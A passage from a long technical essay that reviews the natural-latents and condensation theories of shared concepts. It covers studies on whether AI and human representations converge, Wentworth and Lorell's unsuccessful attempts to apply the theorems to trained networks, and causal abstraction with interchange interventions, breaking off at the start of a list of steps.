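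The theory is harder to apply to pictures. Someone might describe a picture of a tree with one latent for the tree's overall shape and another for the details of a branch. The theory works well if you can infer the overall shape without looking at the branch, as you can when the branch is only a twig. But a branch that makes up a third of the tree is both a detail and part of the evidence for the overall shape, and the theory's conditions then conflict.

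Eisenstat's random walk example suggests what agreement might look like in such cases. Suppose two people summarize the same walk by noting its position at a few moments, then at moments between those, and so on. They choose different moments, so no entry in one person's notes corresponds to a single entry in the other's. But a few of one person's entries will often determine an entry of the other's fairly well. Eisenstat asks whether any closer match is possible. If not, we would need to read a few of an AI's latents to translate one human concept, which would still be useful.

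### Doubts about the assumptions

As with natural latents, two agents have to start with the same observables and the same probabilities for them. Eisenstat calls the observables "given variables" because dividing experience into variables already imposes concepts on it. Demski prefers to think of them as the questions an agent cares about. Either way, the theory takes the variables as given, as Garrabrant accused Pearl of doing.

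The problem of agents that almost agree also applies to condensation. In the million-bit example, Alice's and Bob's natural latents are very different, yet each gives a nearly perfect condensation under its owner's beliefs.

According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, and he would rather explain what different agents have in common without assuming this. But Demski notes that Eisenstat's mathematics so far does give conditions under which one set of latents is correct.

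In the discussion of Demski's article, one reader worried that the best library might simply have one notebook per question. Demski replied that the optimum typically recovers the meaningful latents, and that working through examples would show this. The map supports his claim, since a question about all the houses would require 36 × 20 = 720 bits with separate notebooks, compared with 188 with the structured model.

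Demski himself raised the more serious objection that the rule for fetching notebooks is artificial. Suppose one notebook contained instructions for deciding which others to fetch. The library that required the least reading would then hold a separately compressed answer to every request, and shared concepts would disappear. Penalizing storage as well would bring them back, so he suggests studying the trade-off between storage and reading. The agreement theorems rely on the existing rule, and there is no evidence yet that brains or neural networks face constraints of this kind.

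Another reader asked why the theory should give any hope for interpretability, when different AIs might organize information differently and an AI built to be interpretable might not be competitive. Demski answered that Eisenstat had proved minds will share structure under some conditions, and that the structure is interpretable because it is useful for answering questions. The reader remained pessimistic about such mathematical theories, partly because they tend to ignore the computation required. Demski had already conceded in his article that condensation ignores this completely.

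### Computing a condensation

Eisenstat's paper defines a good condensation but gives no algorithm for finding one. With 36 observables, there are almost 69 billion sets that a latent could contribute to, so checking them all is infeasible for much larger numbers of observables.

The theory also needs a probability distribution, which researchers have tried to replace with computer programs. In Jeremy Gillen's simplified version, *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, a main program prints the data with the help of a list of stored strings. To score part of the data, you delete as many strings as you can while the program still prints that part correctly, then add up the lengths of what remains. For a picture of two red squares, the list would ideally have one string for red squares in general and one for each particular square. Printing a single red pixel then takes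 the main program and two strings, which is wasteful, but the same three pieces print the whole square.

This version fails on a random sequence in which 70% of the digits are 1s. A thousand such digits contain about 881 bits of information, but storing each digit separately takes at least 1,000 bits, because a string can't be shorter than one bit. The best program would either ignore the bias toward 1s or group digits together, so that looking up one digit means reading a whole group. Gillen describes a possible fix of Eisenstat's, in which the main program assigns probabilities to the other strings and improbable strings count as longer. He also notes that most useful concepts are bigger than one bit.

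In April 2026, one researcher computed the score on real networks, and knew of nobody who had computed it before. The observables were the words in short passages of text, and the candidate concepts came from the internal state of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, after it had read each passage. The experiment compared concepts extracted by a sparse autoencoder, which describes each internal state using a few features from a large set, with those extracted by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most. The researcher turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept and used its mutual information with each word to determine which words it was about.

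On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did better than principal component analysis on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature picked out "once upon a time there was a". It did worse than principal component analysis when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. The autoencoder tended to use a separate feature for each word, while principal component analysis split the words into broad groups, which conveyed more with the few features allowed. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately.

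The score therefore gives sensible rankings on small, controlled problems, although the results depend on choices that the theory doesn't settle, such as treating word positions as the observables. The experiment didn't test Eisenstat's central claim that two sets of concepts that both score well contain the same concepts. The researcher suggested a fairly simple way to check this, by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the results.

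## Do AI systems and people share concepts, and does that support the theory?

Even if minds converge on the same concepts, natural latents may not explain why. An AI could end up with human-like concepts simply because it learned from human text, and finding those concepts inside it would then be no evidence that mediation or redundancy played a role. Convergence is also only partly established, though Wentworth and Lorell treat it as a fact in need of a theory. Networks that learn from the same kind of data develop similar representations, but vision models and language models agree mostly about broad categories.

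### The evidence Wentworth and Lorell cite

Part of their evidence is that babies learn words quickly, which suggests that people share concepts, but people also share a brain design. The rest of the evidence comes from AI networks, which appear to contain representations of concepts that people recognize. Engineers can also graft part of one network onto another, or merge two networks' weights, and get a system that works. Merging usually requires two networks with the same architecture, so it is weak evidence about different kinds of mind. Grafting is more informative because it can join networks that learned from different collections of photographs.

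Wentworth and Lorell also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Shallow Review lists the paper among the outputs of research on natural abstractions, though the paper's argument doesn't use natural latents.

A network represents each image or sentence as a long list of numbers, so you can ask which other items it places closest to a given one. Huh and colleagues compared networks by how far these neighbours overlap. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in networks A and B, the score is

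average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

A score of 1 means the two networks choose the same neighbours for every item. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed with each other more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues also took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours. Better language models agreed more with vision models.

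The highest score was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

### Vision and language

Several later studies tried to answer that question. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. Many similarity measures give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and the score rises as the representations contain more numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

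To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that these no longer matched their images, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correction greatly weakened the trend for measures of the overall layout of a representation. For linear CKA, one such measure, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The representations of better models were therefore more alike in which items were close together, but not in how far apart items were.

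Neighbour overlap has a different weakness, which is that it can be high just because the models have few images to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed this by using far more images. With only 1,024, a vision model and a language model may both match a car with another car because nothing else is close. With millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they lower the overlap. The score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement, so the larger collection doesn't make all models look different.

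Agreement between vision and language models held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, but this tests only for coarse similarity. Richer captions improved agreement only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models.

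Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with capability levelled off for recent language models on reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced this partly to poor captions. Language models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated with their similarity to a vision model at 0.66 when people had written detailed captions, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. They found no significant relationship between similarity and mathematical ability.

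Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. That is higher than the 0.16 Huh and colleagues found, but the test again used 1,024 images and ten neighbours. The results again support the trend for coarse similarity, but they don't resolve the objection about detail.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that greater scale won't close the gap between vision and language models' representations. They tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". For the vision models, they represented each concept by the average of several photographs. The language models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and the vision models less than 45%. If two sets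 of representations contain different analogies, no linear map can translate every concept from one to the other. They blame the data, since a photograph can't show everything that a word like "France" conveys.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that all networks will end up with the same representation, but weaker evidence against natural latents, because the translation that Wentworth and Lorell guarantee can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Their guarantee also covers only agents that model the same observables, whereas one of these networks processes only pictures and the other only words.

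An experiment in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closer to that assumption. Several world models learned to predict how the same environment would change. For several pairs of high-quality models, a simple mapping from one model's representations to the other's preserved the ability to plan. The results also depended on the models' architecture, so learning the same environment didn't make every pair compatible.

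### Features shared between language models

Language models all learn from text, so they should be easier to compare. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on four small language models from different developers, with a separate translation for each model into and out of a common list of features. The shared list explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' internal states as four separate autoencoders did. Descriptions of what the shared features meant in one model also applied in another.

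However, training rewarded the autoencoder for using one model's features to reconstruct another's internal state, so some of the agreement was built in. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared list can be learned for these models, not that the models would have developed it independently.

Autoencoders trained separately agree much less, even on a single network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. For one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model, only 30% of the features in one autoencoder had a close match in the other. For a much smaller language model, the figure was 42%. Among nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight, and many of the unmatched features still had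 clear meanings.

These results show that an autoencoder's list isn't the only reasonable way to divide up a network's internal state. This matters for Wentworth's plan, which needs the network's own units and not just a convenient set. The results don't show that networks lack shared concepts, because both autoencoders in each pair were applied to the same network.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur from one starting point to another carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's state and predict its output. The other features change individually but lie within the same low-dimensional regions each time. Two maps of a town could differ in the same way if one used north and east as its axes and the other used northeast and southeast. This resembles Eisenstat's theorem, in which groups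 of latents match although individual ones may not, but the paper didn't test that theorem.

### Comparisons with people and monkeys

Agreement between AI systems is useful for alignment only if people share the concepts too. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) broke down the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and counted how often each one reappeared across models. People found the recurring dimensions easier to interpret than those specific to one model. The recurring dimensions also better predicted people's similarity judgements and activity in the part of the macaque brain that recognizes objects. The objects' categories didn't fully explain the match.

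Language models show some of the same agreement. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which people, ChatGPT-3.5 and a Gemini model that handles both text and images judged which of three objects was the odd one out. The study used 4.7 million of these judgements, covering 1,854 objects. The models' choices reflected interpretable dimensions, such as whether something is an animal, that closely resembled those behind people's choices. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), all 15 models tested had a statistically significant match with brain regions that respond to a concept in both words and pictures.

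Large differences can remain even when AI and human concepts match significantly. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that perceptual systems differ systematically, which contradicts strong claims of universality. An AI might group animals and tools as people do but still define "harm" or "consent" differently, and tests on everyday objects can't rule this out. Some human concepts may also depend on how a human mind is built, which would limit how well any theory of the environment could explain them.

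### The case for shared data

Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain the coarse agreement they found. The explanation could apply much more widely, because people wrote the text that language models learn from and took the photographs that vision models learn from. They photographed scenes that interested them, using cameras designed for light that humans can see. A vision model and a language model may both learn the concept of a car because their data come from people who drive cars, photograph them and talk about them.

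Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also decided what those instruments should measure. A system trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics or protein folding might develop concepts with no everyday counterpart. Researchers also choose the test data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the model, so models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the similarity alone.

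Shared data can't fully explain why networks with different designs learn similar concepts, because the same data fit both colour and grue. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations will work as a network takes on more tasks, that larger networks are better at finding the best one, and that networks tend to learn simple solutions. Another possible reason, based on natural latents, is that some concepts can be recovered from many different parts of the data.

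The macaque results also count somewhat against the shared-data explanation, because macaques don't learn from the internet. But macaques live among objects about the same size as those around us, and their visual system is closely related to ours. The results therefore extend the evidence to another primate, which falls far short of covering every possible mind.

The shared-data explanation and the natural latents theory could both be right. A latent is natural with respect to particular observables, and human photographs and text may have their own natural latents. That would be enough for many practical purposes as long as developers train AI mostly on human data. It wouldn't support Wentworth's stronger claim about a wide variety of minds, and it gives less reassurance about systems that learn mainly from simulations or their own experience.

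### What would count as evidence for natural latents

A similarity score doesn't show whether mediation and redundancy hold. If two networks both stored a complete copy of every image in the same format, they would get a perfect score, but redundancy would fail because you couldn't work out the whole image from any one patch. Now suppose one network stores the temperature of a gas as an ordinary number and another stores it in a scrambled code. Temperature would be a natural latent, and each network's version would determine the other. But the gas samples stored closest together in one network would match those in the other only by chance, so a score that compares neighbours would be low.

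If a vision model can compute "car" from a picture and a language model can compute it from the caption, then "car" is by definition redundant over the picture and caption. Mediation requires that the caption tell you nothing more about the picture once you know what the models have in common. Whether this condition holds is an open question, and none of these similarity scores measures it.

Similarity scores also can't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state appears in response to horses and also to cows on a dark night, it might represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Two networks with the same state would get a high score under either interpretation, but an alignment researcher who wanted to use the concept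 would need to know which was correct.

Huh and colleagues also have a mathematical argument for convergence that doesn't need natural latents. Imagine that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one phrase. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the two matching phrases do. Many networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur together from ones that don't. Under suitable conditions, the best such network gives observations a and b a similarity equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

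PMI(a, b) = log₂ ( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ).

The vision and language networks therefore arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one assumption fails in practice because real captions leave things out. But the argument shows that networks can converge for reasons unrelated to redundancy. For two flips of a coin from the bag, the value is 0.71 bits for two heads and −1.47 bits for a head and a tail. Ideal networks of this type would all learn these numbers, even though the kind of coin is a poor natural latent when each observable is a single flip.

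For a useful test, researchers would therefore have to specify in advance which concepts networks will share. They could generate artificial data with two hidden variables that are equally helpful for prediction. One, the redundant variable, would be recoverable from any part of an example, and the other only from all the parts together. They could then train networks with different designs and see which variable appeared in them more consistently. If the redundant variable did, that would favour natural latents over an explanation based on shared data alone, because both variables come from the same data.

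Wentworth and Lorell's theorems imply that some possible agent could lack the second variable, not that trained networks usually will. Deriving this prediction also requires assuming that networks tend not to share concepts unless the theorems guarantee it, so a failed test might refute only that assumption.

In 2021, Wentworth proposed computing a simulated system's summaries and then checking whether networks learn them. This gives roughly the right kind of prediction, because the shared-data explanation doesn't identify the summaries beforehand. None of the convergence studies computed summaries this way, and nobody seems to have published a test that compares redundant concepts with equally predictive ones that aren't redundant. Any direct support for the theory would have to come from attempts to apply the theorems to networks.

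## Have the theorems worked on trained networks?

The theorems have not worked on trained networks so far. Wentworth and Lorell's main attempt to use natural latents inside a trained network was an image editor, which took them three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 and didn't work well. Wentworth was more satisfied with an earlier, rougher experiment, but he had set a lower bar for it. That experiment also predates the theorems and tested only a loose version of the idea.

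### Early experiments on handwritten digits

Wentworth's first tests used small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. With one network, which classified the digits, he tested a hypothesis about "peak breadth", which is how far a network's weights can change before its performance suffers. But the few digits that the network misclassified, or only just got right, dominated every measurement, and the effect he had predicted hardly mattered.

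A second kind of network drew digits from a short list of input numbers. Wentworth computed its Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes when you nudge each input number. A standard decomposition of this table identifies the nudges that change the picture most and the changes to the picture that no nudge can produce. He then chose inputs that made two separately trained networks draw nearly the same digit. The ways that digit could vary were roughly the same in both networks.

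He also compared separate chunks of a single picture. He found, roughly, that distant chunks all responded strongly to the same few nudges and otherwise responded to different ones, as they should if they share only a small summary.

The result for chunks looks a little like a natural latent, because the few shared directions affect every chunk and account for what distant chunks have in common. However, the result holds only for tiny changes around a particular picture. The agreement between networks is also weak evidence that they work alike inside, because any two networks that have learned to draw digits well have to vary them in much the same ways. Wentworth described this work as rough heuristic testing and said it revealed little about the networks' internals.

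In another early attempt, Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade both tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, the grid of living and dying cells that Garrabrant used to illustrate histories. It basically didn't work, even though the game's rules fit in a sentence or two. Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022. The failure helps explain why nobody seems to have carried out the test he proposed in 2021, which starts by computing a simulated system's natural summaries.

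### The image editor

At the end of 2023, once their mathematics could handle approximation, Wentworth and Lorell turned to what they call the theory-practice gap, the distance between their theorems and a working tool. They wanted a product so that repeated feedback from users would show them how well the theory worked and let them improve it.

Wentworth and Lorell chose to build an image editor. They planned to take a standard image-generating network, find natural latents among its internal variables, and let people edit a picture by changing those latents. Similar tools already existed, but the two hoped natural latents would match human concepts better, so that an edit would feel like directly changing a thing in the picture.

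Getting a theory to work in practice usually takes many rounds of trial and insight, even if the theory is right. Wentworth and Lorell tried to skip these rounds by doing the easiest and crudest thing at every step. They thought this probably wouldn't work, but expected to learn something from the failure. The editor performed poorly, they learned very little from it, and they now consider the project a pretty major mistake.

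Wentworth said that the editor was about as successful as his earlier digit-drawing network, but that the bar was now much higher. With the digits, he had been satisfied if anything moved in any natural way. An editor has to make specific changes, such as moving one person's head.

This failure is weak evidence against the theory, because the project took so many shortcuts that nobody could tell whether one of them was at fault or whether natural latents don't match human concepts. This is also why the project produced so little feedback. A slower version that checked mediation and redundancy at each stage might also have failed, but the checks would have shown which stage went wrong.

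Pictures can be edited through a network's internal concepts. *Painting with Concepts* describes a working editor that the interpretability company Goodfire built in 2025. Users change the network's internal state through features found by sparse autoencoders. The editor doesn't use natural latents. An editor based on that theory would have to beat it, since the theory was supposed to find better concepts than methods of this kind.

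### Fluids, and work by others

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. A simulation of the air around a wing can't track every small eddy, so people have to work out which summary statistics matter at each scale and code them by hand. Ideally, a theory of natural latents would provide a way to find those statistics automatically. Wentworth thought a simulator built this way could make all existing fluid simulators obsolete, but by the end of the year the project had produced nothing notable.

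Two of the open problems in Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* would matter here. First, natural latents may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, such as pressure and temperature in the gas law, but they do little to determine the law itself. Second, it is unclear how to fill in realistic detail from a summary. Generating the detailed motion of a small region of fluid, for example, would first require realistic detail around its edges, and nobody knows how to produce that either. At least part of the difficulty arises before anyone tries to interpret a trained network, since neither the fluid project nor the Game of Life attempt depended on doing so.

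At the end of 2024, the two were working on another project with an image generator. *The Plan − 2025 Update* mentions no result from it and says their main focus had shifted to finding the next piece of theory. The proof in their 2025 paper implies a translation between two agents, which might one day help map an AI's concepts to a person's. A reader asked whether they had tried to implement it, but the discussion that followed was about a mathematical point in the same question.

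Other researchers have measured things that resemble parts of the theory. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes an experiment on wide networks that classified digits or small colour photographs. The researchers kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer, switched off the rest and measured how well the network still worked. The test error scaled as one over the square root of the number of neurons kept. On the training images, the error approached zero once the group was large enough, so any random group of that size could identify an image's class.

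This is close to redundancy, with groups of neurons as the observables and the image's class as the latent. Mediation would also require that two groups of neurons give no further information about each other once you know the class, even though both respond to the same photograph. Also, the experiment studied neurons, whereas Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts of the outside world.

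### A doorstep camera

A small example shows what makes the theorems hard to apply to a real network. Suppose a camera photographs a doorstep at random times, half of them by day. The left half of each picture shows the street. The right half shows the doorstep, where a visitor stands in half of the pictures, equally often by day and by night. Each half reveals whether it is day or night, and the two halves share no other information, so whether it is day or night is an exact natural latent over them.

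A network that has learned to describe these pictures has two internal units. Unit A is on if there is a visitor. Unit B is on if the doorstep is empty by day or has a visitor at night. Together, the units mediate between the two halves of the picture, so by Theorem 2 they must determine whether it is day. It is day if exactly one of them is on.

Now suppose you have only the network and some photographs, and want to find this out.

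The theorems start from a joint probability distribution, but a network consists of weights. The weights determine what units A and B do for a given picture, but not how often each kind of picture occurs, so you have to estimate the distribution from samples. This is easy for two units, which have only four possible joint states. But GPT-2 small, the language model in the condensation experiment, represents each word with 768 numbers. Even if you recorded only whether each number was positive or negative, there would be 2⁷⁶⁸ possible states, or about 10²³¹.

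In a million samples from a space that large, almost every state would appear only once, and the obvious way of estimating entropy would fail. If you flipped a coin for each sample, each state would appear to determine its coin flip, because you would never see the same state with a different result. Every latent would look perfectly redundant for the same reason. Any two halves of the network's state would appear to share about 20 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a million, even if they were unrelated, so almost every small latent would seem to fail mediation. Better estimators exist, but they depend on assumptions about the data that may not hold.

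Activations are also real numbers, so if one is an exact function of another, they can share infinitely many bits. Rounding avoids this, but the number of shared bits then depends on how finely you round, with each extra decimal place adding about 3.3 bits.

To get results, researchers tend to substitute a quantity that is easier to measure. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) compresses a language model's internal state into a set of features. It then tests whether the high-level features at one word predict those at the next word about as well as the full state does. This is an information-theoretic question, but the paper uses R², the share of variation that a trained predictor explains on new data, and notes that R² isn't a direct estimate of conditional entropy.

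The tools for finding a natural latent may depend on the units of measurement, even though the latent itself would not. Multiplying a network's internal state by a constant loses no information, just as changing from metres to feet loses none. But when the same method ran on rescaled states from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, it learned different features, and R² fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

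### Independence depends on the pictures

Everything inside a network without randomness is a function of its input, so any independence between its parts depends on how the inputs are distributed. In the doorstep example, units A and B are independent. If the camera instead took 90% of its pictures by day, the units would share 0.53 bits of information even with the same weights, because a visitor would usually mean that B was off.

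The same thing happens in large networks. If inputs vary slightly around one picture, with covariance matrix Σ, the activations have a covariance of approximately

J Σ Jᵀ,

where J is the Jacobian of the activations. The weights fix J, while Σ comes from the data. Two parts of a network can therefore look like separate modules on one set of images and like a single module on another. An account of a network in terms of natural latents is really an account of the network together with a dataset. This is a problem if an AI later meets situations that its overseers' dataset didn't cover.

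### Choosing what to observe

The two halves of the doorstep picture are good observables because the camera never moves. In ordinary photographs a head can be anywhere, so no fixed patch always shows part of it. A head's position is redundant over the parts of the face, since you can estimate it from an eye or the chin. But to use those parts as observables, the editor would first have to find the face, which is much of what the theory was supposed to help with.

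Even with a good set of objects, there are many ways to group them. Robert Adragna, a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's posts, pointed out that N dogs can form a huge number of groups (2ᴺ, counting every subset). The dogs in any group share whatever makes them dogs, plus whatever else they have in common, such as grey fur and three legs. He asked which of these latents we should expect an advanced AI to learn. One answer is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, and "dog" covers far more than "grey three-legged dog". This is a sensible way to rank latents, but someone would still have to compute the ranking.

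The observables also determine how much a natural latent has to include. Suppose a random 10% of the doorstep pictures show snow, visible in both halves. The day-or-night variable then has a mediation error of 0.47 bits, and the exact natural latent combines that variable with the presence of snow. The day-or-night variable is still redundant, so the network's internal state still has to determine it, but a procedure that searches for natural latents would return the combination. Two halves of a real photograph share the lighting, style, type of camera, place and much else, so their natural latent, if there is one, could combine many concepts that an editor would then have to separate.

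Image generators already have internal variables that engineers call latents. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) explains that the word has drifted from its statistical meaning. These latents are compact versions of a picture, and often a fixed function of it. They capture what matters visually, but their definition doesn't require mediation or redundancy, so they may not be natural latents.

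You could instead divide the network's own state into many small observables, but the errors add up. For n observables, the mediation error is

I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(X₃;X₁,X₂|Λ) + … + I(Xₙ;X₁,…,Xₙ₋₁|Λ).

If you treated each of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's state as an observable, and each one after the first added only 0.01 bits, the bound would be 7.67 bits, which is too large to be useful for a yes-or-no concept. Grouping the numbers into two halves, as Wentworth and Lorell do with die rolls, removes the dependence within each half from the bound. But two halves of a network's state probably share many concepts, whereas die rolls share only the die's bias.

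### Where the concept is stored

In the doorstep network, you can't tell whether it is day from unit A alone or from unit B alone. Someone who checked the units one at a time would conclude that the network had no concept of day. Checking the only pair would reveal it. With 768 units, there are 294,528 pairs and about 2 × 10²² groups of ten to search, and the theorem doesn't help with that search.

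Real networks spread concepts across units in this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses networks that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match. The obvious method is to decide whether each pair matches and then compare the answers. Researchers couldn't find these intermediate answers in any set of neurons. They found them only after a change of coordinates that made each new variable a mixture of many neurons. An interchange intervention swaps part of a network's state on one input for its state on another. This can test whether the network uses a proposed location, but someone has to propose the location first.

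Wentworth accepts that natural latents tell us much less about how information is represented than about which information has to be passed around. One proposal for studying representation is to look for characteristic shapes in a network's activations. Adam Shai and his co-researchers started with a toy model whose latents they already knew. Under the proposal, researchers would instead start with a network trained on real data, look for sets of activations that resemble smaller parts of themselves, and use their symmetries to work out which latents the network had learned. They wouldn't have to choose the latent in advance, but they would have to find such shapes in real networks, where the data are much less orderly.

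Even after all these steps, a small difference between the person's predictions and the network's could break the guarantee, as with the million-bit line.

### Images or text?

Wentworth and Lorell chose image generators deliberately. Wentworth thinks most interpretability research should use them too, and he calls the field's focus on language models a mistake. In the forum discussion of their paper, he said that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency.

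He argues that researchers should be trying to learn about real people and dogs, and should care about the words "people" and "dogs" only as far as they help with that. If researchers find a statistical link between the two words in a language model, working out what it implies about real dogs is a separate and complicated question. In an image generator, they have to work up from edges and fur before they reach dogs, but they can then learn fairly directly from a link between the dog and the person in a picture where dogs tend to be in relation to people.

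Several interpretability researchers disagreed. One replied that images are messy, because each is a grid of coloured dots showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle, while text is cleaner and maps more naturally onto the concepts people use. The researcher argued that to reason about a room from an image, you first have to turn the dots into "that is a chair", and that in text this step is already done. Wentworth answered that this step is one of the main things researchers need to understand, because it connects what is inside a network to what is outside it.

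A different objection was that the kind of training data may not matter much yet, because interpretability researchers are still asking how networks divide into modules or correct their own errors. The answers are probably similar for any network trained on realistic data, since photographs and internet text both reflect the structure of the world. Wentworth thinks researchers are stuck on these questions partly because they study language models.

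Critics also argue that researchers should test their tools on the systems they will eventually need to understand. One compared this to climbing equipment, which should be tried on large cliffs if it is meant for them, even if the climber never reaches the top. Wentworth worries more that findings about today's models could stop being useful for future ones. A future system might be a single, much bigger reasoning model that in effect simulates a whole society of people talking to each other, and its words could then relate to its effects on the world in a very different way.

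The theorems give no reason to prefer either side, since an observable can be any variable. You can usually tell a news article's topic from any one of its paragraphs, just as you can tell a bicycle's colour from any patch of its frame. Wentworth's preference makes sense if the aim is to discover which patterns in the physical world are natural, but less if the aim is to check what concept a language model associates with the word "consent", since no photograph shows consent directly.

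An experiment from cognitive science gives each side some support. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) studied small recurrent networks used as models of human decision-making. Networks trained on symbols reproduced people's behaviour poorly. They did better when the researchers retrained the input layer on natural inputs and kept the recurrent weights learned from symbols. Their internal dynamics then became indistinguishable from those of networks trained on natural inputs from the start, unless the researchers also kept the old output layer. Natural inputs therefore made the networks more human-like, as Wentworth might expect, but the core of the computation carried over from symbols, as his critics would predict.

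The image editor used the kind of network Wentworth recommended, but it still fell well short of moving one person's head on request. Using images instead of text leaves most of the problems in the doorstep example unsolved, including how to choose the observables and where to look for the latent.

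## How does causal abstraction compare as a formal account of concepts?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a neural network does internally. Both causal abstraction and the theory of natural latents give a precise meaning to the claim that a network contains a concept, but only causal abstraction comes with an experiment that researchers already run on language models. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and developed the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The main weakness of causal abstraction is that a flexible enough search can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

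### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, x, y and z. You suspect that it adds x and y first and then adds z. You write this down as a high-level causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. Here the rules are S = x + y and output = S + z, and S is the concept you are looking for.

To test the idea, you run the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3, which gives 6, and on a source input of 4, 6, 5, which gives 15. S is 3 for the base and 10 for the source. If you run the high-level model on the base but set S to 10, it outputs 10 + 3 = 13. You then do the same to the network with an interchange intervention, which means running it on the base but replacing the part of its internal state that you think holds S with the value that part had on the source.

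If the network now outputs 13, your hypothesis has passed one test. An output of 6 would suggest that the part you replaced has no effect, and 15 would suggest that it carries z as well as S. If the part held y + z instead of S, the output would be 12.

One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

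The full theory asks for more than matching outputs. It needs a map τ from the network's internal states to values of the model's variables, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the model. For every allowed intervention i, these must satisfy

τ(network after i) = model after ω(i).

Causal abstraction requires that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the model. Mathematicians say the interventions commute with the map. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy checks only the output, so even a perfect score leaves the model's inner variables and mechanisms untested.

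### Searching for the variable

Early work on causal abstraction looked for each variable in its own group of neurons. This can fail even in a very simple network. Suppose the adding network has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8z
h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6z
output = −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂.

The output is always S + z. But if you replace h₁ with its source value, you get 5.48, and if you replace h₂, you get 15.52. Neither is 13, so you would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute S. In fact 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals S, so S has a direction of its own that lies between the two units. You can replace only the part of the state along that direction:

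new state = base state + P(source state − base state),

where P keeps the component along the chosen direction and removes the rest. The output is then exactly 13.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to find such directions automatically. It works as follows:

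1. Choose a layer to search, and decide how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
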